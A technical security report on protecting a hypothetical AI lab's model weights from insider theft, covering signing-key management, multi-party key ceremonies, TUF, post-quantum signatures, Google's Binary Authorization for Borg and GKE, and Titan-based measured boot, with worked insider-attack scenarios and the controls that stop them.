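Separate keys make recovery easier, but they don't protect the weights equally well. A thief with only the serving-software key can't sign malicious firmware, which could survive a reinstallation of everything above it. But the serving software handles decrypted weights, so its key is enough to steal them, and it is the key the lab uses most often and with the fewest people involved.

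Expiry also works only if the server enforces it. The boot ROM usually has no clock it can trust, so a lab can't rely on dates at the first stage of start-up. Some chips instead have space for several root keys and tiny fuses that permanently disable one of them. A lab that buys servers with only one fixed root key may have to replace them if that key leaks. (Refusing old images that carry a valid signature is a separate problem.)

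### How MSI, several computer makers and Microsoft lost control of keys

In spring 2023, a ransomware group broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of computers and motherboards, and later published stolen files. Binarly, a firmware security company, found that the files included private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116 products. Boot Guard checks the first firmware a computer runs against a key whose hash the manufacturer burns permanently into the hardware, so MSI could not simply replace those keys on machines it had already sold. The attackers could copy the keys because they were stored as ordinary files. Keys generated in a hardware security module (HSM) and marked as non-exportable would not have been in the stolen data.

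In July 2024, Binarly disclosed a different failure, which it called PKfail. American Megatrends International supplies firmware to many computer makers, and its development software included sample keys for Secure Boot, the feature that decides which operating systems a machine may start. The keys' certificates carried warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST", but manufacturers shipped hundreds of models with the sample keys still installed, including some Supermicro servers. Someone had also posted one of the private keys on GitHub, protected by a four-character password. A lab can prevent this by having its signing service reject any production image that trusts a test key, and by checking the keys in new servers when they arrive.

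The third case involved a key for signing login tokens, the short messages that prove a user has signed in. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China, Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft key to forge tokens and read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the work of a US government panel, calls the intrusion preventable and describes several causes:

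- Microsoft created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process.
- No automated system alerted staff to old keys that were still active.
- The key was only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let it work for business and government accounts too.
- Microsoft lacked the logs to find out how or when the group had stolen the key.

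Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including one that an insider stole the key when it was created. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key, but took six months to correct the statement publicly. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know what had happened.

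The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, narrowing what each key can do, and storing keys in isolation, in HSMs where feasible. It also wants cloud providers to log all access to these keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires. It accepts that HSMs may not be practical at every scale, but an AI lab signs far fewer images than Microsoft signs logins.

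Microsoft learned of the theft from a customer, the US State Department, which had noticed unusual access to its mailboxes. If a lab's code-signing key leaked, the lab would have no customer to alert it, because the forged signature would appear only on its own servers.

### Four ways to require several people

Nobody should be able to use the root key alone. The table compares four ways to require *k* of *n* key holders.

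| Method | How it works | Where the whole key exists | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSM quorum | The module signs only after *k* holders insert their smart cards | Inside the module | A flaw in the module or its settings could bypass the rule |
| Secret sharing | *k* holders combine their shares to recover the key | In the computer that combines the shares | Whoever controls that computer can copy the key |
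| Multiple signatures | Each holder signs with their own key, and the server counts the valid signatures | Nowhere, because there are *n* separate keys | The server's checking software has to support it |
| Threshold signatures | Each holder computes part of a signature, and *k* parts make a complete one | Nowhere, if the holders create their shares jointly | The mathematics is complex and standards are immature |

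A toy example shows how the second and fourth methods differ. Suppose the secret key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to use it. A dealer draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives Ana, Ben and Chen each a share, which is the line's height at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 respectively. Their shares are 10, 13 and 16. Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out its height at *x* = 0, which is the key. Ana and Ben calculate 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One share alone is consistent with any possible key. A scheme that needs three people uses a curve that three points determine.

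With secret sharing, the key, 7, now exists on the computer that did the calculation. Someone who controls that computer can copy the key and sign alone from then on, whereas before two people had to collude.

For the threshold version, suppose that signing means multiplying the key by the file's hash, and that the hash is 5. Ana computes 10 × 5 = 50 and Ben computes 13 × 5 = 65. They combine the results in the same way as before: 2 × 50 − 65 = 35. That equals 7 × 5, the correct signature, but neither of them has calculated 7 or revealed a share. (Anyone could divide 35 by 5 to find this key. Real schemes use arithmetic that nobody knows how to reverse in a reasonable time.)

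Threshold signatures suit servers that can check only one signature, but a lab may struggle to find an approved product. The US National Security Agency's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists threshold signatures among the techniques with no generally approved solution for national security systems. In October 2026, NIST was still holding preview talks for its call for threshold schemes. Multiple signatures are easier to audit because each one identifies its signer.

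All four methods fail if the key holders can't see what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign large transfers. The thieves had altered the web page the signers used, so the signers saw a routine transfer but approved a different one. Each of the lab's key holders should therefore compare the hash with a value they obtained independently, on a device that the signing staff don't control.

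### Choosing three of five

With a *k*-of-*n* rule, *k* dishonest holders can misuse the root key, and the lab can still use it after losing up to *n* − *k* shares. A share here may be a smart card, a separate key or a mathematical share. The last column assumes that each of five holders independently has a 5% chance of losing their share before the lab next checks the shares.

| Holders required | Colluders needed | Lost shares the root survives | Chance of losing the use of the root |
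|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 | Less than 0.0001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 | 22.6% |

Requiring three of five cards is a reasonable compromise, provided the losses are independent. Five cards in one safe could all burn in the same fire, and a facilities manager with the combination and a list of PINs could use them all.

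The lab should also treat a lost share as possibly stolen. If an outsider has two of the five, a single dishonest holder can supply the third. The remaining holders should promptly issue a new set and make the old shares unusable. With secret sharing, this can require a new key, because three old shares would still reveal the old key.

An insider who can misuse the serving-software key does not need the root key, so requiring three of five keyholders to approve use of the root key does not raise the lab's overall minimum number of colluders to three.

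### A root-key ceremony, step by step

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed procedure for creating or using an important key. If one person created the root key in private, nobody else could be sure that they hadn't kept a copy. For a 3-of-5 root protected by an HSM quorum, the invented lab could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the people.** The lab picks five key holders from different teams and sites, a leader who holds no card, and an outside witness. Everyone receives the script in advance.
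2. **Prepare the equipment.** Staff buy two HSMs and a laptop with no disk or wireless hardware. Two people independently build the laptop's software and compare the hashes.
3. **Check the equipment.** On the day, the witness compares serial numbers and tamper-evident seals with the purchase records. Cameras record the room, and nobody brings in a phone.
4. **Set the rules.** The leader configures the first HSM to require three of five cards and to block export except to the second HSM. Each holder receives a card and chooses a PIN in private.
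5. **Create the key.** The HSM generates the root key. Everyone writes down the hash of the public key from the screen.
6. **Certify the other keys.** Three holders insert their cards to sign certificates for the firmware, kernel and serving-software keys. Before each signature, they compare the key's hash with a printed copy that they brought themselves.
7. **Make and test a backup.** Three holders authorise a copy to the second HSM. A different group of three then uses it to sign a test message, so that all five cards have been in use at least once.
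8. **Store everything.** The witness seals the HSMs in numbered bags, which go to safes at two sites. The holders store their cards elsewhere, and the lab destroys the laptop.
9. **Check the servers.** When new servers arrive, someone who was at the ceremony confirms that they contain the public key whose hash everyone wrote down.

ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, holds public ceremonies of this kind for the key that secures the top of the domain name system. It postponed one in February 2020 because a safe would not open. A lab should have a tested backup at another site before it needs to revoke a key urgently.

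### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for software updates that stay reasonably safe even if an attacker steals some of the keys. It divides the work among four main roles, each with its own keys and a threshold for how many signatures it requires. TUF lets adopters set the thresholds and lifetimes, and the ones below are choices for the invented lab.

| Role | What it signs | Threshold | Expiry | What a thief with enough of its keys can do |
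|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role | 3 of 5, offline | One year | Replace every other key |
| Targets | The hash and size of each genuine image | 2 of 4, offline | Three months | Approve a malicious image, if they can also get it delivered |
| Snapshot | The current version of every targets list | 1, online | One week | Very little without the timestamp key |
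| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | 1, online | One day | Hide new updates for as long as they keep the key |

A server begins with a copy of the root list that it already trusts. To look for an update, it does the following:

1. It checks for a newer root list. It accepts one only if enough keys from the old list have signed it, and enough from the new list too.
2. It downloads the timestamp, checks the signature and expiry date, and learns the hash of the latest snapshot.
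3. It checks the snapshot, which gives the current version of each targets list. This prevents an attacker from mixing an old kernel with new firmware.
4. It checks the targets list and learns the hash of the new image.
5. It downloads the image and rejects it if the hash differs.

An insider who steals both online keys can delay security patches but can't get a server to accept an image they built themselves, because that takes two of the four targets keys. If two targets keys leak, three root holders can sign a new root list that excludes those keys. Servers stop trusting the leaked keys as soon as they receive the new list. An attacker who blocks the new list can keep servers on the old one only until it expires.

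TUF also lets the targets role delegate signing, so the lab could assign firmware to a group of people, two of whom must sign, and serving software to a single online key behind the signing service. The single key is convenient when engineers release serving software every day, but it brings back the weakness in the key hierarchy, so the signing service's checks have to take the place of a second signer.

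TUF controls only which updates a server accepts. An administrator who can write an image to the disk another way bypasses TUF, and then only the start-up checks, which use separate keys, can stop the server from running the image. Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, uses TUF to distribute its own keys, with a root that three of five keyholders must sign.

### Signatures that a quantum computer can't forge

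Another of Microsoft's 46 hypotheses was that the attackers had a quantum computer that could break public-key cryptography. An attacker with such a computer could calculate a lab's private key from its public key and forge the lab's signatures without help from the key holders. No publicly known quantum computer can do this yet, but the NSA says RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which most current signatures use, both need replacing.

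Firmware signatures are the most urgent because many devices can't change the algorithm that checks them. A server the lab buys in 2027 may still be running in 2033 with the same algorithm fixed in its boot ROM. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* calls this threat "Trust Now, Forge Later". NIST's plan for replacing the vulnerable algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

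NSA recommends LMS or XMSS for signing firmware and software. Both depend only on hash functions. In a simplified version, the signer prepares two secret numbers for each bit of a file's hash, one for 0 and one for 1, and publishes the hashes of both. To sign the file, the signer reveals the secret number that matches each bit. Anyone can then hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes.

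Each set of secrets is safe for only one signature. Suppose the hash has four bits, and the signer uses the same set for files with hashes 0110 and 1010. An attacker who sees both signatures knows both secrets for the first two bits and can forge signatures for 0010 and 1110. Real schemes use much longer hashes and a more compact method, but reuse weakens them too.

An LMS key combines many one-time sets under one public key. With 1,024 sets, a lab that signs one firmware release a week would have enough for almost 20 years. The signer has to keep a record, called the state, of which sets it has used. If an HSM fails after signature 500 and an administrator restores a backup from signature 450, the next 50 signatures will reuse old sets. Two HSMs with copies of the same key could also reuse sets during normal operation.

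NSA therefore advises signers to manage the state in hardware, such as an HSM, and requires backup procedures to prevent reuse. A lab could give each HSM its own LMS key and buy servers that accept either key. It should also require two people to restore a backup, because an insider could reuse sets deliberately.

ML-DSA, a newer standard based on lattices, has no state to manage. NSA also allows it for signing firmware and considers it reasonable for labs that need many signatures or sign in several places. Stern (2026), who leads NSA's work on quantum resistance, presented the same list of algorithms in March and expected no major revisions.

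NSA's rules apply only to US national security systems, but they influence what suppliers build. New purchases must comply from 1 January 2027. Equipment that can't support the new algorithms must be phased out by the end of 2030, and using the algorithms becomes mandatory by the end of 2031, with some exceptions. For federal agencies more broadly, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives a deadline of 2030, brought forward from 2035, while *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives 2031.

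At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published results that weaken the mathematics behind ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. Otto reported that Anthropic described no practical break but was "somewhat less confident" in both standards over the long run. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to speed up their move to quantum-resistant cryptography, starting with high-risk systems.

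*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that AI companies had also told the US government about discoveries that affect some cryptography already in use. NSA and two other US agencies said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But in an advisory on 2 December, NSA asked organisations to prioritise firmware signatures and the keys fixed in hardware, which may be impossible to update after purchase. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to migrate faster, though it advised most users to take a measured approach.

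These events strengthen the case for LMS or XMSS in the first stage of start-up, where a lab can't easily correct a bad choice. Neither scheme uses lattices, so Anthropic's results don't affect them. ML-DSA is easier to justify for the kernel and serving software, as long as a firmware update can replace it.

The lab can't make this choice alone, because suppliers design the chips. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in AI accelerators take years to develop, and that labs have to approach suppliers during hardware design. Before buying servers already on the market, the lab should ask which signature algorithms the boot ROM can check and whether the lab can replace the root key later.

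## Refusing to run unapproved services: Binary Authorization for Borg

A server can use signing keys to check its firmware and kernel when it starts. In a large data centre, though, a central scheduler often sends the serving software to a machine that is already running. An insider who can give the scheduler orders may be able to have it run their own program, with permission to read the weights, without altering anything the server checks at start-up.

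Borg is Google's scheduler. An engineer submits a job whose configuration lists the containers to run, their command-line flags and the resources they need, and Borg chooses the machines. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Borg runs Search, Maps and YouTube and launches more than 4 billion containers a week, too many to check each one by hand.

Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) is a check that Google runs automatically before Borg starts a job. It is the forerunner of SLSA, which Google released in 2021 so that other organisations could use the same ideas. Google last updated its main public description of BAB in May 2024, and some details may have changed since, but Lees and Chuvakin still described the same basic check in November 2025.

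### Why Google checks code when it is deployed

Whether a program is dangerous can depend on where it runs and what data it can read. A serving program that writes its memory to disk is useful for debugging a toy model on a test machine, but with access to the real weights it could help someone steal them. The build service has no information about where a program will run or what data it will read, so Google applies the rules at deployment and attaches them to the identity under which the program runs.

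A service identity is an account that belongs to a service instead of a person. Suppose the identity *model-server* may read the weights. At Google, only the employees responsible for running a service can deploy jobs under its identity. Without a further check, any of them could run any program as *model-server*, and Google would have to trust them all. In 2019, Google described Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) as a move from trusting an identity and everyone who can use it to trusting specific reviewed code.

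### One job from review to certificate

A new version of a serving program would go through the following steps:

1. **Review.** At least one engineer other than the author approves the change, and the system's owners must agree to it. Most of Google's code is in one repository, so one review system covers it.
2. **Build.** A central build service compiles the program, isolated from the employees who request builds. It signs a provenance record for the result.
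3. **Container.** The program goes into a container. Engineers don't edit containers that are already running, and replace them with new ones instead.
4. **Request.** An employee or an automated release tool asks Borg to run the container as *model-server*.
5. **Policy check.** Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, asks BAB whether the job meets the policy for *model-server*. It does this even if the requester has permission to deploy.
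6. **Certificate.** If the job passes, Borg Prime gives it a certificate for *model-server* and starts it. If it fails, the job doesn't start.
7. **Access to data.** The job presents its certificate to the service that stores the weights, which checks whether *model-server* may read them.

The certificate makes the check harder to avoid. If an insider runs a program on a machine without going through Borg, the program has no certificate of its own, and the weight store should refuse its requests. The program might still steal another job's certificate or read that job's memory, so the machine needs protection too.

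Borg Prime is an attractive target because it issues the certificates. Anyone who could alter it single-handedly could let any program act as *model-server*. Google runs its scheduler on dedicated machines and puts tight automated and manual controls on the systems that enforce BAB. A lab that builds something similar should add the controller's administrators to its list of people who can change what a server runs.

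### The three default rules

Every service on Borg must have its own policy. The service's owners write it, and changes to it need the same review as code changes. The default policy has three rules.

| Rule | What it requires | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable code | A signed build record leads from the container back to source code that people can read | A program that an engineer built on a laptop |
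| Submitted code | The source comes from a specified place in the official repository | A program that the official service built from an engineer's private copy |
| Submitted configuration | Flags, arguments and other settings go through the same review as code | An approved program started with a harmful option |

Google keeps the source code for at least 18 months, even if nobody submitted it to the official repository. If an engineer builds a suspicious version for a test and then deletes their copy, investigators can still read the code. A lab that might discover a theft years later would need to keep its source for longer.

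The rule on submitted code checks where the code came from and relies on the repository to enforce review. Google writes only that submission "generally implies" a review. If a repository administrator can push a change without review, BAB will treat that change as submitted code and let it run.

BAB also re-checks jobs at least once a day, which can find jobs that started under an older policy or skipped the check at deployment. The re-check notifies the service's owners but doesn't stop the job. One of those owners could be the insider, so a lab should alert its security team as well.

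A daily check would also usually raise the alert only after the weights have gone. Copying the invented lab's weights takes about 27 minutes. If the copying starts at a random time, the chance that the check runs during it is 27 ÷ 1,440 (the minutes in a day), or about 2%.

### An engineer tries to run a modified serving program

Suppose the invented lab installs a similar system. Ana works on the serving team and has permission to deploy jobs as *model-server*. She writes a version of the serving program that copies the weights, and tries to run it.

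| What Ana tries | Where it fails | Who could help her |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys a version she built on her laptop | At the policy check, because it has no valid build record | Another deployer can't help, because the check applies to them too |
| Has the official service build her unreviewed branch | At the policy check, because the code isn't in the official branch | A reviewer who approves the change |
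| Starts the approved program with a flag that exposes its memory | At the policy check, because nobody approved the flag | A reviewer who approves the new setting |
| Loosens the policy for *model-server* | In the repository, because a policy change needs review | A reviewer who approves the new policy |
| Runs her program under a test identity with looser rules | At the weight store, because the test identity may not read the weights | Someone who can edit the store's list of permitted identities |

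Without the policy check, Ana's permission to deploy would have been enough for the first three attempts. The check means she also needs a reviewer to approve her change, so the help of a second deployer is no use to her. If Ben knowingly approves the change, the code enters the official branch and passes every later check. An automatic release, or an honest colleague who notices nothing wrong, can then deploy it. Ana and Ben can therefore steal the weights together, and Ana can do it alone if she fools an honest reviewer.

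The last row of the table shows a way one person might reach the weights alone. At Google, a service's owner decides which other services may call it. If one owner of the weight store can edit its list of allowed callers alone, that owner can add a test identity and then run anything under it. The list needs the same two-party review as the policy for *model-server*.

The new system doesn't yet reduce the number of employees who could act alone, which is still 13. The eight deployment administrators also control boot policy, so any of them could load a kernel they built themselves beneath the scheduler. Any of the five editors of the key-release policy could still send the decryption key to their own machine.

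### Access to a service that is already running

BAB checks a job's contents when the job starts. Someone with command-line access to the machine could change the program afterwards, or copy its certificate, without deploying anything. Google acknowledges this risk in *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, and describes a separate set of controls called No Persons, or NoPe.

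Most Google staff have no command-line access to production machines. They use tools that accept only a fixed set of commands, and a second person must approve the risky ones. Employees who need more access can request temporary membership of a service's identity, usually for less than a day, if they give a reason and a colleague approves. A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure can still open a full session if someone else authorises it.

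Google makes one exception, for emergencies in which it has locked itself out of its own systems. A single person can then log in with keys that Google keeps offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session. AWS, by contrast, claims that nobody can log in to a Nitro host at all. In a count of how many people must collude to gain access, anyone who could obtain one of Google's keys alone counts as needing no accomplice.

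A later copy of the same document adds that Google disables core dumps, also called crash dumps, to avoid losing powerful secrets. A serving program's core dump could contain the weights, so a lab should disable core dumps too, even though this makes crashes harder to investigate.

Other jobs on the same machine are a further risk. By default, the containers on a Borg machine share one kernel, so an unreviewed job that exploits a kernel flaw might be able to read its neighbours' memory. Google sorts its jobs into four classes to reduce this risk:

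| Class | Typical jobs | Where they can run |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Services critical to all of Google's security, such as access management | Dedicated machines only |
| Sensitive | Services that handle user data or could cause widespread outages | Production machines |
| Hardened | Less critical jobs that BAB covers or that run in a sandbox, a restricted environment | Production or development machines |
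| Unhardened | Everything else, including untrusted code | Development machines |

In the invented lab, *model-server* would belong in one of the first two classes. Dedicated machines would be safer, and they might cost little extra for large models, because a model that fills a machine's accelerators leaves little room for other jobs anyway.

### Exceptions, emergencies and outside code

In June 2024, Google reported that BAB covered "the majority" of its production workloads. Services without sensitive data can have a looser policy, which may require only auditable code or turn BAB off. In rare cases, a service that handles sensitive data can get an approved exception, and a service can also opt out of the check at deployment with an adequate reason. Google doesn't publish how many services have exceptions or have opted out. An auditor should ask for the full list of exceptions and compare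 it with the list of identities that can read weights, because any overlap would again let one person acting alone reach the weights.

In an emergency, a developer can override the check by giving a justification. BAB then logs the job with a snapshot of its code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the identity. Notifying them can't undo a copy of the weights, which could take only 27 minutes, so a lab should require a second person's approval before any override on an identity that can read weights. Google has a similar requirement for emergency access to its most critical services.

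Outside code gets a weaker review than Google's own. When Google imports a change from an open-source project, it verifies that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version, but it often doesn't have the same review controls for every change outside developers make. Once the code is in the official repository, it can satisfy the rule on submitted code just as Google's own code can. BAB would therefore not have stopped a backdoor like the one in XZ if someone had imported the compromised version in good faith.

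Google advises other organisations to keep a repository of all their third-party code and vet it regularly. The invented lab's internal package store, which has a two-person rule for additions, can do this for the libraries inside *model-server*.

### Machine-learning code that changes too fast to review

Google says human review before deployment doesn't suit high-frequency data analysis or the iterative development of machine-learning code. A researcher may change an experiment dozens of times in a day, and waiting for a colleague each time would make the work very slow. Google says that alternative controls compensate for the missing review but doesn't describe them, so people outside Google can't judge whether the controls would stop an insider.

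*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a 2024 paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google, describes other difficulties. Training often involves a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. It may run across several systems, and its specialised hardware makes sandboxing harder. Because training runs are long and expensive, many training libraries let people load new data or code into a run that has already started, and a check at deployment can't cover code added this way.

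Teams that serve models have an easier task. A serving program is ordinary software that may run unchanged for days, so its engineers can submit every change and setting for review. They still have to prevent the program from loading unreviewed code while it runs. Model files could carry such code; Chaudhuri and colleagues note that several models shared publicly in 2023 and early 2024 contained malicious code. A lab can avoid this by storing weights in a format that holds only numbers and reviewing any scripts that accompany a model.

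Researchers who need the same weights for experiments are a harder problem. Suppose 40 of the invented lab's engineers can run unreviewed code under an identity called *research*, and *research* can read the weights of the lab's best model. Each of them could copy the weights without anyone's help, so the number of employees able to do this would rise from 13 to 53. Strict rules for *model-server* would make no difference, because an insider would use *research* instead.

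The lab should therefore separate the two identities and give *research* as little access to the weights as it can. Many experiments need only the model's answers, which researchers can get by sending prompts to *model-server*. Others can use a smaller model. Engineers speeding up the serving program can often test it with random numbers in place of the weights, since the processor does much the same multiplications. For research that needs the real weights, the lab could cut the machines off from outside networks and require a colleague to approve each run.

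Chaudhuri and colleagues also describe a plan to sign each model's provenance and tie it to the service identity that trained the model. This would let Google detect an insider who altered the weights, but it wouldn't stop one who copied them.

### What other companies can deploy

Other companies can't install Borg, but many use Kubernetes, an open-source scheduler that does a similar job. Google sells a check called Binary Authorization for Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), its hosted version of Kubernetes, and some other platforms. In *Deploy only what you trust*, Guo introduced the product and said it was based on technology that Google had used internally for almost a decade. Guo argued that restricting who can deploy isn't enough when dozens of teams may be deploying hundreds of times a day.

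Google Cloud's Binary Authorization product checks signatures on container images. After a required step, such as a build or a security test, a person or program signs the image's hash. The customer's policy lists the public keys used to verify the required signatures, and GKE blocks any image without those signatures. Customers can set different rules for different clusters or service accounts, so a lab could have a strict rule for the account that reads weights.

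The GKE version differs from BAB in several ways that matter to an insider.

| Question | BAB on Borg | Binary Authorization on GKE |
|---|---|---|
| What does a program need? | By default, a build record that leads to submitted code | Signatures from whichever signers the customer chooses |
| Does the check cover flags and settings? | Yes, by default | No, its rules apply to container images |
| Who can change the policy? | An author with a reviewer's approval | Anyone to whom the customer gives permission |
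| What if the checking service fails? | Deployment stops unless someone uses the emergency procedure | GKE runs the image and logs the event |
| Are running jobs checked again? | At least once a day, with a notice to the owners | Only through a preview feature that writes log entries |

The gap in settings would allow Ana's third attempt. Guo says the GKE product uses a Kubernetes component that sends images for approval. According to Kubernetes' *Image Policy API (v1alpha1)*, such a request contains the image names, some labels and the part of the cluster where the job will run. It doesn't contain command-line flags, so a checker that receives only this request can't detect whether Ana has changed one. A lab could build the settings into the signed image and use a separate rule to reject any job that overrides them.

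Google's *View audit logs for GKE* explains that if the checking service is unavailable or too slow, GKE runs the image and records the result as unknown. An insider could wait for an outage, or try to cause one. In the version for customers' own clusters, Google lets administrators change a setting from "Ignore" to "Fail", which blocks images during an outage. Gatekeeper, an open-source program that enforces rules on Kubernetes clusters, also lets jobs through by default when it is unreachable, according to its *Failing Closed*. Blocking will cause a lab more outages of its own, but it is usually worth it for an identity that can read weights.

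Exemptions are easy to overlook. The GKE product always allows images from certain paths, including some that Google needs to start a cluster, and customers can add their own. If a lab exempts a whole folder, anyone who can upload to that folder can run any program. Exempting one exact image by its hash is safer. A deployer can also skip the policy by adding an emergency label to a request. This leaves a log entry but by default doesn't need a colleague's approval.

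The invented lab can make up for many of these differences with its existing signing service. If the policy for *model-server* accepts only that service's signature, GKE indirectly enforces every check the service makes before signing. The lab should also keep the policy in its protected branch and let only an automated tool apply it, so that nobody can edit it alone. Google recommends separate projects for the policy, the public keys and the signatures, which makes it easier to put different people in charge of each.

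Since July 2026, the product has also accepted ML-DSA signing keys, according to Google's *Binary Authorization release notes*. Labs that don't want to depend on Google can use an open-source alternative, such as the one described in Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*. That controller checks signatures and provenance, and replaces movable tags with exact versions so that the approved image is the one that runs.

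### What is lost without one repository and one build system

Google found BAB easier to introduce because most of its teams already shared a repository, review process, build system and scheduler. A rule such as "the code must come from the official repository" is simple when there is only one repository. Lees and Chuvakin say that enforcing such rules across teams that use different tools is a huge challenge.

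Suppose the invented lab has three repositories and the policy for *model-server* accepts code from any of them. Two of them enforce two-party review. The third belongs to a research team whose members can approve their own changes. The number of colluders needed to attack through the source code is then min(2, 2, 1) = 1, so Ana can attack alone by putting her program in the third repository. The lab can prevent this by naming a single repository in the policy and moving everything that *model-server* needs into it.

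Extra build systems cause similar trouble, because each has its own administrators and its own way of recording provenance. *Google's Use the SLSA check* describes a feature that compares running containers with their provenance, including the source repository. The feature trusts only one builder, Google's Cloud Build, so a lab with three independent builders can't rely on it and has to do the comparison in its signing service. BAB now supports other source control and build systems inside Google, though enforcement details differ between them.

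Lees and Chuvakin recommend that a central team control the path to production and provide the tools everyone else uses. This closes many other routes to production, but it also gives that team a lot of power. The lab should require two-party review of the team's own changes, and the reviewers should come from outside the team when a change affects *model-server*.

A company that already runs hundreds of services can't block every non-compliant one on the first day. Google began with a trial mode that logged violations without blocking them, and found that its operations staff spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, it now usually enforces the rules almost from the start. A lab can begin with the few identities that can read weights and extend the rules to other services later. Its auditor should check that those identities have left trial mode, because a policy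 in trial mode lets every image run, however strict its rules are.

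## Tying machine credentials and weight decryption to approved images

Thirteen employees of the hypothetical lab can still reach the weights without anyone else's help. Eight are deployment administrators, who can load a kernel they built themselves onto a server. The lab's key-release service gives the decryption key only to images on an approved list, but it relies on each server's kernel to report the hash of the image the server is running, and a kernel built by an administrator can report any hash. The other five can edit the list.

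The lab needs a report that the kernel can't falsify to stop the eight, and it has to control edits to the list of approved images as strictly as image signing to stop the five.

### What a signature check lets through

A server that only checks signatures at start-up will run any validly signed image, including an old kernel with a flaw that the lab has since fixed. With measured boot, each layer records a hash of the next, so the lab can let the server get its secrets only if the record matches the image the lab intended it to run.

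| Image on the server | Signature check alone | Secrets tied to the measured image |
|---|---|---|
| Current approved kernel | Runs with secrets | Runs with secrets |
| Home-made kernel without a signature | Doesn't run | May run, but gets no secrets |
| Old signed kernel with a known flaw | Runs with secrets | May run, but gets no secrets once the lab stops accepting it |
| Debugging version that someone signed by mistake | Runs with secrets | May run, but gets no secrets |
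| Current kernel with a harmful change that reviewers approved | Runs with secrets | Runs with secrets |

A security chip keeps the record in a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. To add a measurement *m* to the current value *r*, the chip stores

*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The firmware adds the kernel's hash before the kernel starts. A home-made kernel can add more measurements afterwards, but it can't restore the value that the approved kernel would have left, because its author would have to find an input that produces one particular hash. The first measurement is the weak point, since no earlier layer checks whatever takes it. That job should go to a separate chip or to code that nobody can change.

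The lab can use the register in two ways. In hardware attestation, the chip signs the register's value and sends it to another machine, which decides whether to trust the server. In sealing, the chip encrypts a secret and decrypts it only when the register holds a chosen value.

### Google's Titan chip

Google's servers contain Titan, a security chip that Google designed. *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017) explains that the chip sits between the memory that stores the boot firmware and the first component that reads it. Titan can hold the rest of the machine in reset until it has verified that firmware.

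Google ties these measurements to each server's machine credential, which consists of a private key and a certificate from Google's internal certificate authority. Machines check each other's certificates before they exchange traffic, so a server without a credential can't take part in production. Google (2024) describes five steps for sealing a credential during a software update:

1. The system that manages the machines starts the update and tells the credential system which versions the server should run.
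2. The credential system asks Titan for a sealing key that works only if the server boots those versions.
3. It checks that the key's conditions match the intended versions, then issues a new credential.
4. It encrypts the credential with the sealing key.
5. The server stores the encrypted credential on its disk, and Titan decrypts it at later start-ups if the measurements match.

Suppose Chen, a deployment administrator, loads a home-made kernel onto such a server. The measurements no longer match, so Titan doesn't decrypt the credential. The server gets no work until an automated repair system fixes it. Google calls this implicit attestation, because a server that can use its credential must have booted the right software.

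If researchers find a flaw in kernel version A, Google installs version B and issues every server a new credential that only version B can unlock. It also revokes the old credentials, because otherwise an insider could boot version A again, unlock the old credential and rejoin the network with a kernel they know how to break into. Google handles flaws in boot firmware the same way.

Titan's own firmware can have flaws too, so Google binds the chip's keys to firmware versions. Version 6 can obtain the keys for version 6 and earlier, but version 5 can't obtain the key for version 6. (One way to do this is to make each version's key the hash of the next version's key, so that anyone with a newer key can calculate the older ones, but not the reverse.) After fixing a serious flaw, Google issues credentials bound to the new version, and a chip with the old firmware can't decrypt them. Newer firmware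 can still read secrets that the chip sealed before the update.

The scheme depends on step 1 because Titan enforces whatever versions the management system specifies. Anyone who can change the intended version on their own can set it to a kernel they built themselves and will get a valid credential for it. An auditor should find out how many people it takes to change the intended version and how many it takes to change the credential system.

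This protection also depends on genuine chips. Google records each Titan chip's unique keys when it is made, and Savagaonkar and Porter wrote that a quorum of administrators directs the authority that certifies the chips, much as keyholders control a root signing key. Google also considers attackers who tap the connection between Titan and the main processor to capture the decrypted credential. In 2024 it was still developing a standard defence.

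### Servers with several chips to check

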